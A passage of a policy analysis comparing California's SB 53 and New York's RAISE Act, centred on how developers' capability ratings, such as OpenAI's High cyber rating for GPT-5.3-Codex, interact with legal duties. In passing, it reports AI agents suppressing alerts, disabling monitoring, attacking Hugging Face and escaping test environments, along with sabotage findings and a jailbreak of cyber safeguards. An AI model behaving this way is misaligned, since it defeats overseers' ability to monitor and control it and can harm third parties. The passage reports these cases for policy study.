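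The duty was gone from the bill by the end of the summer. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on 2 and 5 September. At a second hearing on 11 September, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the Assembly had substantially changed the bill on the floor, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The table compares the amendments Wiener agreed to in July with the enacted law.

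| Matter | Amendments agreed in July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The developer publishes its thresholds, how it assesses them and what it will do at each | The developer describes how it approaches defining and assessing thresholds |
| Report on each new model | It states whether the model has reached a threshold, and the reasons for releasing it | It summarises the risk assessments and their results |
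| First time a model reaches a threshold | The developer reports it to the Attorney General within 15 days | No specific duty |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for a state agency |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million for a repeated violation of the most serious kind | $1 million per violation |

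In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns. Its long list of changes does not separately mention the removal of the duty to report when a model reaches a threshold. The closest item limits some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and reaching a threshold in a test does not itself cause harm.

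The committee's September analysis also no longer quotes Google or OpenAI on thresholds. It mentions none of the four determinations, although all had been public for a month. For biological weapons, it still relies on the 2023 classroom exercise.

Anthropic did not bring up its own finding either. Its letter of support, which the committee reproduces, does not mention Claude Opus 4 or ASL-3. In it, the company argues that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already do, citing its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards. It warns that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic's published proposal for transparency rules was also the source of a $100 million revenue threshold that the committee adopted in July, below which the law would not apply. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

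After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office returned to the expert report in a press release, *What They Are Saying*. The release quotes the report's sentence about "concerning capability jumps" and inserts the names of OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets. It names no model or threshold, so a reader learns that the companies had reported something worrying but not what they had decided. It describes the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, which is again an argument about the format.

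### What the enacted findings kept

California statutes often begin with findings, in which the legislature gives its reasons. A reference to the companies' determinations would most naturally appear there. The full enacted text, available on the legislative tracker GovBuddy's page *SB 53* (2025), contains two findings that come close to such a reference.

One finding states that the expert report and testimony at hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities" that could pose catastrophic risk. The expert report discusses Claude Opus 4, but the legislature did not repeat or endorse the report's statements about the model. The other finding directly acknowledges where the format came from, recognising that the major developers have made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", and adds that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

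The bill's wording also became more cautious over the summer. The July draft referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including biological attacks, but the enacted text states only that "there is concern" that it could. Between the two versions, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced three determinations that added to the companies' earlier warnings. The legislature probably would not have weakened the wording if it had been relying on those warnings as evidence, though the change may simply have been a compromise to secure agreement.

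### Which companies and risks the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The law calls the developer of such a model a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

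A company's opinion of its model therefore does not affect whether the law covers it. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the law should depend on the model's risk rather than the developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The expert report had also warned against limits based on the developer's size. A rule based on capability would have addressed the objection, but it would have required an official test of capability, which California did not have.

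The law's central term is catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
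- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The second item is narrower than in the July draft, which covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted definition leaves out assistance when a human directs the attack. Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about that kind of assistance, because the level in question describes a model that makes attacks much cheaper for the people who carry them out. The committee had used the alert to argue for thresholds, but the final law does not require one for this danger.

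### Expert-level help and help for novices

SB 53's item on weapons is the part of the law closest to the companies' biological thresholds. Those thresholds specify who receives the help (a person with basic scientific training for Anthropic, a novice for OpenAI), whereas SB 53 specifies how good the help must be, regardless of who receives it. According to the committee, a model with such a capability does what would previously have required an expert's knowledge, for example by guiding a user through making a deadly pathogen.

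The two tests would often give the same result, since a model that can stand in for an expert is likely to help a novice a great deal. But a model can meet one without meeting the other. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most virologists on laboratory protocols, which is expert-level help in an ordinary sense, yet OpenAI did not class it as High. In Anthropic's trial, plans were much better with Claude Opus 4 but still had critical flaws. That is substantial help for a beginner, but less than an expert adviser would provide.

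The required harm also differs. Anthropic's threshold requires only that a person could obtain or make a weapon. California's law requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, which is closer to Google DeepMind's reference to mass casualties.

SB 53 does match the companies' approach in one respect, by focusing on how much risk a model adds. The expert report had recommended examining this "marginal risk". The law excludes information that the public can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot defend its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. This test resembles Google DeepMind's comparison with an attacker who uses no generative AI, and is stricter than the "marginal-risk" clauses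 that European officials discussed in 2026, which allow that defense.

The definition is therefore related to the companies' criteria but does not match them. The drafters had read a report that used the word "novices" and quoted two thresholds about people with little training, but they kept a different test, "expert-level assistance", which was already in the 8 July version and did not change after the determinations that followed. The definition also determines which dangers a company must write about, whereas a company's own threshold determines when stronger safeguards are due. The statute's grade is "format adopted".

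### A company's own policy becomes binding

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, applying safeguards based on the results, using outside evaluators, protecting model weights from theft, and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The thresholds may have several levels. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

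SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should lie. The EU Code at least requires a framework to be state-of-the-art and to include one risk tier that the model has not reached. California requires a company to describe how it incorporates industry best practices, but officials cannot reject a framework because its thresholds are too high.

SB 53 nevertheless requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company's determination about a model can have legal consequences. Had the law been in force and applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have broken it by ignoring the precautionary rule in its own policy. The law would not have required precaution from a company whose framework called for action only after proof. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a company's promise of precaution requires.

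A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. A system card or model card can contain all of this. A finding that a company "could not rule out" a dangerous capability is an assessment result, so a company that makes a precautionary determination on that basis would normally have to include it. But a summary need not contain test scores. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reported an alert without the figures from its main exercise, would probably have met the requirement.

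Senator Scott Wiener's office contrasts SB 53's public disclosures with the more detailed documents that companies send privately to a regulator in Europe. For models that a company uses only internally, California's disclosures are also private. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

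The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, the theft of model weights if it leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a developer finds in testing that its model can help people make a biological weapon, it has no incident to report until harm results.

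The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The rule would therefore apply to a company that hid a bad test result but rarely to one that used poor judgement, since most determinations depend on ambiguous evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4's uplift score was just below Anthropic's limit, and a company that had declared the model safe on that basis could have defended its decision as reasonable.

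Only the Attorney General can bring a case. The highest penalty, $1 million per violation, is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is strong for biological risk because the main evidence is in a company's test results. The audits in the July draft would have let an outsider see those results.

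### Duties in 2026 and the first state reports

The leading developers already published frameworks and system cards when SB 53's duties began in January 2026, so they did not need to create a new kind of document. Under the law, however, a large developer can no longer drop the practice or depart quietly from its own rules. It can still rewrite those rules without the state's permission, provided that it publishes the new text and its reasons. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped organising its Responsible Scaling Policy around safety levels, and SB 53 allows this sort of change in a statutory framework.

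From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on whistleblowers' disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so they are unlikely to identify a model or the threshold it reached.

By the same date, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. It would then have a reason to examine the companies' determinations as evidence, which no provision of SB 53 required the legislature to do. The July draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the enacted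 law the department can only recommend changes, and legislators would have to pass another bill to make them.

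## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute: how a company's own rating can create a legal duty

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though it doesn't name any model or safety level. In February 2026, the law's second month in effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement. The accusation depended on a rating OpenAI had given its own model.

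### A precautionary rating for cyberattacks

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. As with biology in 2025, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the level but could not rule it out.

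OpenAI based the rating on three tests. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the new model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. The largest difference was on Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a complete attack. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex in eight. OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary for the High level but not sufficient, so the company still had to decide whether to give the model that rating.

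Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision less carefully. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported him as saying that the model was the first to hit the High category.

### Two readings of one promise

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan reported that the group alleged OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

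OpenAI made the promise in a table in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside OpenAI. That entry does not mention autonomy. The neighbouring risks column describes models that could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, in a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

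The Midas Project interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI interprets it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions.

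The wording of the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. The disputed entry is conditional on large-scale internal use, and the entry on misuse applies only to external deployment, so OpenAI wrote conditions into this column where it wanted them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it can make, with supporting evidence, to show that it has addressed the risk from a misaligned model. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and that the company still has to demonstrate it.

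At least one outside reader had understood the framework in much the same way when it was new. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had encouraged readers to take the text literally by saying in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that the thresholds "map to specific operational commitments".

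Parts of the framework also support OpenAI's reading. The framework calls the entries in the safeguards column guidelines, and the company's procedure for choosing safeguards starts from how a harm could happen in the planned deployment. If the harm requires long-range autonomy, a model without it does not create the risk that the safeguards address. A separate table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. Without an autonomy condition, that entry would also have applied to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, even though the biology entries require no protection against misalignment.

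OpenAI's account of what its drafters meant is plausible, but the Midas Project's reading fits the published text better. Outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published, so the text should count for more than an intention the company explained ten months later.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds to believe that the model could not act alone for long periods. Its spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI used proxies because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no set threshold.

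Some outside evidence supported the company. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, reports that it still had weaknesses in long-horizon planning. The model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, the firm's test of multi-stage attacks. It also failed OpenAI's hardest scenarios, including one that required it to avoid a network's detection systems.

Other results, several of them in the same system card, supported the opposite view. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model kept control of a machine over an unstable connection, which no earlier model had done reliably. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the model was still producing new results after "tens of hours" of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found few signs of covert behaviour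 but a greater ability to sabotage AI research when told to do so. It noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to cause harm, and OpenAI's claim about autonomy was such an argument.

OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to each capability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it took a lack of evidence to mean that the model did not have the capability. The two capabilities also overlap, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate complete cyber operations, which comes close to its definition of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, the extra safeguards would have been required on either reading.

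The system card also suggests that OpenAI's existing safeguards could not have met the requirement. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a safety report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly and OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company, a breach was therefore likely.

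### From the rating to a penalty

The possible violation depended on five linked steps, and California supplied only the last two. In Nolan's account, neither side disputed that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework.

| Link | In this case | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | The framework defines High cyber capability | A definition that the model clearly did not meet |
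| Determination | OpenAI treats the model as High because it cannot rule the level out | A decision that the model was below High |
| Promised safeguard | Protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | An explicit autonomy condition, published before the release |
| Statutory duty | SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework | A release before January 2026, when the duty began |
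| Possible penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | A decision by the Attorney General not to sue |

If OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High, this duty would not have arisen. OpenAI had made that decision about the previous model, which its system card, *GPT-5.2-Codex*, called very capable in cybersecurity. The framework's cyber safeguards for the High level therefore did not apply to that model, and nobody could have used SB 53 to enforce them.

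A very small difference in results may have separated the two models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on operational consistency, the skill the company associates with CVE-Bench. The models' scores on that test differ by three percentage points, or about one of the 34 tasks OpenAI ran. If CVE-Bench determined the models' different ratings, a legal duty depended on that difference and on a cutoff the company chose and did not publish in the card.

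OpenAI could also have argued that a precautionary determination creates no duty. Its framework requires safeguards for systems that "reach" High capability, and the company had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it. Unlike Anthropic, whose policy requires precaution, OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But OpenAI made this argument harder to use by writing in the system card that its decision activated "the associated safeguards".

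The disputed safeguards address cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind SB 53 covers. Most of the safeguards OpenAI did apply protect against human attackers.

### The incentive to rate low or write vaguely

OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had cautiously rated the model High. If it had released the same model with the same safeguards but a lower rating, the Midas Project could have criticised the rating but could not have pointed to a broken promise. A company that expects a higher rating to create legal duties has a reason to choose a lower one when the evidence is unclear, as it was in all the cases described so far.

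Vague promises offer similar protection, because a framework that leaves a lot of room for judgement is hard to violate. OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards as illustrative. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the leadership makes the final decision.

Critics thought OpenAI was benefiting from ambiguity after the fact. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous and that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. SB 53 would have allowed an update. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the possible violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little beyond following a plan the company chooses itself.

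Two things limit a company's incentive to give its models low risk ratings. A company that called a model safe when its own tests clearly showed otherwise would risk breaking SB 53's rule on misleading statements. Outside testers also make such results harder to hide, and both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Neither limit would have had much effect in this case. Because OpenAI's rules allow a model to do well on all three cyber tests without being High, the company could have published the same scores, decided the model was below High, and defended that decision as reasonable. Outside review might even have supported the decision. Irregular described the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" and mentioned it alongside the fact that the model did not complete any CyScenarioBench scenario.

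Outside testers also did not control what OpenAI did with their findings. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated the company's cyber safeguards, and other testers found six more. OpenAI still judged that its protections reduced the risk of misuse enough, partly because it could detect and ban people who got past them.

The worry that legal duties will encourage developers to give low ratings is reasonable, but OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against it. SB 53 was already in force when the company chose the higher rating, even though it could have defended the lower one. But no one had yet publicly accused a developer of breaking the law on the basis of such a rating, so later borderline decisions will be a better test.

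### What California did

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the meaning of the disputed promise remains unsettled. There is also no public sign of the clearer framework that OpenAI promised. The same question applies to *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards.

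Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor any capability rating. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", an accusation similar to the Midas Project's, but does so to argue that the company's public assurances about safety were misleading.

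A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a case under the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The penalty would be much smaller than under SB 53 itself. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state is also asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI surrender profits.

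The suit does concern the kind of danger the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta also cited OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

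## New York's RAISE Act: a threshold bill rewritten on California's model

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's duty under California law arose from a rating that OpenAI had given its own model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have made such ratings much less important. It set its own limit and would have barred large developers from releasing any model that exceeded it, regardless of how they had rated the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace its text with a version modelled on California's SB 53, and the replacement has no such limit.

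### The text of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in the Senate on 27 March 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* lists amendments on 3 and 9 June and passage on 12 June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, so the sponsors could have responded to the ASL-3 decision in the June amendments. However, the amended text names no company or model and, unlike SB 53, contains no legislative findings.

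The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a covered model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

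The bill's central term was critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

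In the first case, a human attacker would usually have used the model to cause the harm. The developer would then have been responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Before releasing a model, a large developer had to write and carry out a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe protections against critical harm, security against theft and misuse, and the procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give state officials a fuller one on request. It also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and keep the records until five years after it withdrew the model.

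The June text contained a threshold set by the legislature but did not require developers to have capability thresholds of their own. A developer could have complied without deciding that a model had reached a particular level. In this respect, the bill took less from the companies' frameworks than SB 53 did.

### A judgement about the model itself

That threshold was in a single sentence, which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Officials could have checked most of the other duties by reading the company's documents, but this one required a judgement about the model. A company could have followed an excellent protocol exactly and still broken the rule if its model was dangerous enough.

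The bill did not define "unreasonable". If the Attorney General had sued over Claude Opus 4, neither Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out a dangerous capability nor the model's uplift score would have settled the case. The rule was about the risk from releasing the model, and the statement covered only what it could do without safeguards, so Anthropic could have pointed to its ASL-3 protections. The uplift score does not measure how likely an attack with 100 victims is. The state could still have used the statement as evidence that the company could foresee misuse.

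Under the June text, a lower rating would have protected a developer less than it does in California. A court would have asked the same question about GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI rated only GPT-5.3-Codex High, and could have used the recorded test results to answer it. The rule also applied to much of a developer's own use of a model, because the definition of "deploy" excluded only uses such as training, development and evaluation.

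The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. This is partly right. A judge would have decided whether a company had broken the law, since the Attorney General could only have brought a civil action. But until a court ruled, developers would have had little to go by except the Attorney General's view, and a violation could cost $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

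Others considered the bill modest. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause reading published while the bill awaited the governor's decision, calls it "centrally a transparency bill". That is true of most of its clauses, but the deployment bar and a related duty to implement appropriate safeguards required more than disclosure.

### The governor's rewrite

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes the following year, as New York governors can do. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The objection fits a term as open as "unreasonable risk", and it concerns the bill's drafting rather than how dangerous the models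 were.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Governor Hochul's proposal as a complete rewrite. The two sides seemed deadlocked, with Hochul treating the proposal as her best offer, before legislative leaders won some stronger terms. The sponsors introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026 as S 8828 in the Senate and A 9449 in the Assembly. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the Assembly passed them on 11 March and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

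The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, but the amendment postponing it to January 2027 came eight days later. Read literally, the law therefore banned unreasonably dangerous models in New York for about a week, though nobody is known to have relied on the ban.

The New York State Legislature's amending bill, titled the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with a new one.

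| Matter | Text passed in June 2025 | Text in effect from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, as in California |
| Harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, as in California |
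| Capability thresholds | None required | The developer describes its own, as in California |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No rule, as in California |
| Test results | Records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries, as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, against 15 days in California |
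| Who receives the reports | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, against $1 million in California |

The new definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's phrase "expert-level assistance" for weapons, and a framework must cover the same ten subjects as in California. The legislature also took from California its findings about "concern" over catastrophic risks and about frameworks as an industry best practice. As in California, a large developer can face a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, so a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could arise in New York from January.

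New York's law is slightly more demanding in one place, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the company approaches it. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors count this among their gains, along with the new office, the larger fines for repeat violations and the shorter reporting deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, exempts academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

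The new text keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer events. The June text required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event gave clear evidence of increased risk. Under the new text, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. Neither version lists test results as reportable incidents, so neither would have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report their 2025 determinations to the state within 72 hours.

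The rewrite removed the deployment bar, the duty to have safeguards that prevent an unreasonable risk, and the Attorney General's express power under the Act to seek a court order. The one remaining ban on deployment is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

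On the scale used here, the 2026 law is clearly "format adopted". The June text is harder to grade. It set a legal test for the danger that had worried the developers, which brings it closer to "criterion mirrored" than the other laws, but the test concerned the risk of mass harm rather than how much a model could help a novice or anyone else. "Format adopted" is still the nearest grade because the text required a safety protocol and tests, though it left out the format's thresholds.

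### Developers' warnings as an argument

Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law* reports that lawmakers cited "mounting warnings" from AI developers, safety researchers and national security experts. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement about ASL-3 may have been one of these warnings, but developers had been issuing general warnings for years, and lawmakers could have cited those without knowing about the announcement.

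Gounardes made a different argument in a statement on the bill. He compared a safety plan to the safeguards people would expect from any company working on a potentially dangerous product, and said the bill would ensure that nobody had an incentive to put profits before safety. His argument does not depend on any model having reached a particular level of capability.

In September 2026 Hochul came closer to using developers' statements as evidence. Announcing the next steps for the law, she said that the people building the most powerful systems "are sounding the alarm" and criticised President Trump for not responding, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler 2026) reports that company executives had called for an industry-wide slowdown that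 month. AI agents had also recently broken out of test environments. These events explain her remark better than the developers' determinations, which were more than a year old. Her law was complete by then, so the remark could not have shaped it.

### What the new office may require

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the law. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, came from an AI security company. Developers could begin registering in November 2026 and must do so by 1 January 2027, when their other duties also begin. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November.

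As in California, large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. These summaries could include conclusions about the capabilities of models the public has never seen. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish an annual report with anonymised information on incidents and any changes it recommends to the law.

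DIGIT's power to make rules has the most potential of its powers. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and the law's non-exhaustive examples include information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. DIGIT could probably require developers to report every capability determination, including precautionary ones, which would create a broader version of the duty that California's legislators dropped in 2025. It could not easily bring back the deployment bar, because its rules must implement the law, and the legislature has removed the bar from the law.

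DIGIT has not publicly proposed such a reporting rule. The governor's September announcement listed only duties already in the statute, and none of them refer to capability determinations.

Federal policy may discourage states from adopting ambitious AI rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with federal policy. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

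### A second bill

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a further bill, S 10731, which its supporters call RAISE Act 2.0. It would restore some of what the governor's rewrite removed. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, and DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Coverage would again depend on spending. The bill would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models, so that it would cover a rich company even if it had no product on the market.

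The bill would also require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. This is the closest any New York proposal has come to making a capability determination reportable, but a capability determination and a significant increase in risk would not always coincide. OpenAI could have argued that gpt-5-thinking, despite its High rating, was no riskier than o3, so there was no increase to report. The case for reporting Claude Opus 4 would have been stronger because of its results in Anthropic's trial. A developer would still have to decide what to compare the new model with and how large an increase was significant.

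The sponsors cite recent incidents to argue for the bill. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports it, told StateScoop that every major frontier company had seen its models do things they were not supposed to do, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Snyder wants independent examiners because outside researchers who investigated that attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. Examiners with better access could also review a company's reasons for deciding that a model had or had not reached a threshold.

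## Why the laws took the format and left the findings

By March 2026 the EU, California and New York had all adopted rules under which AI developers write safety frameworks with thresholds. None of the three texts mentioned a developer's findings about a particular model. Four explanations are plausible: the findings came too late, a law is the wrong place for facts about single models, the evidence was too weak, or lawmakers did not want developers' own findings to decide what the law required. The drafts should look different under each explanation, so they give some grounds for choosing between them.

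### Timing and the Seoul commitments

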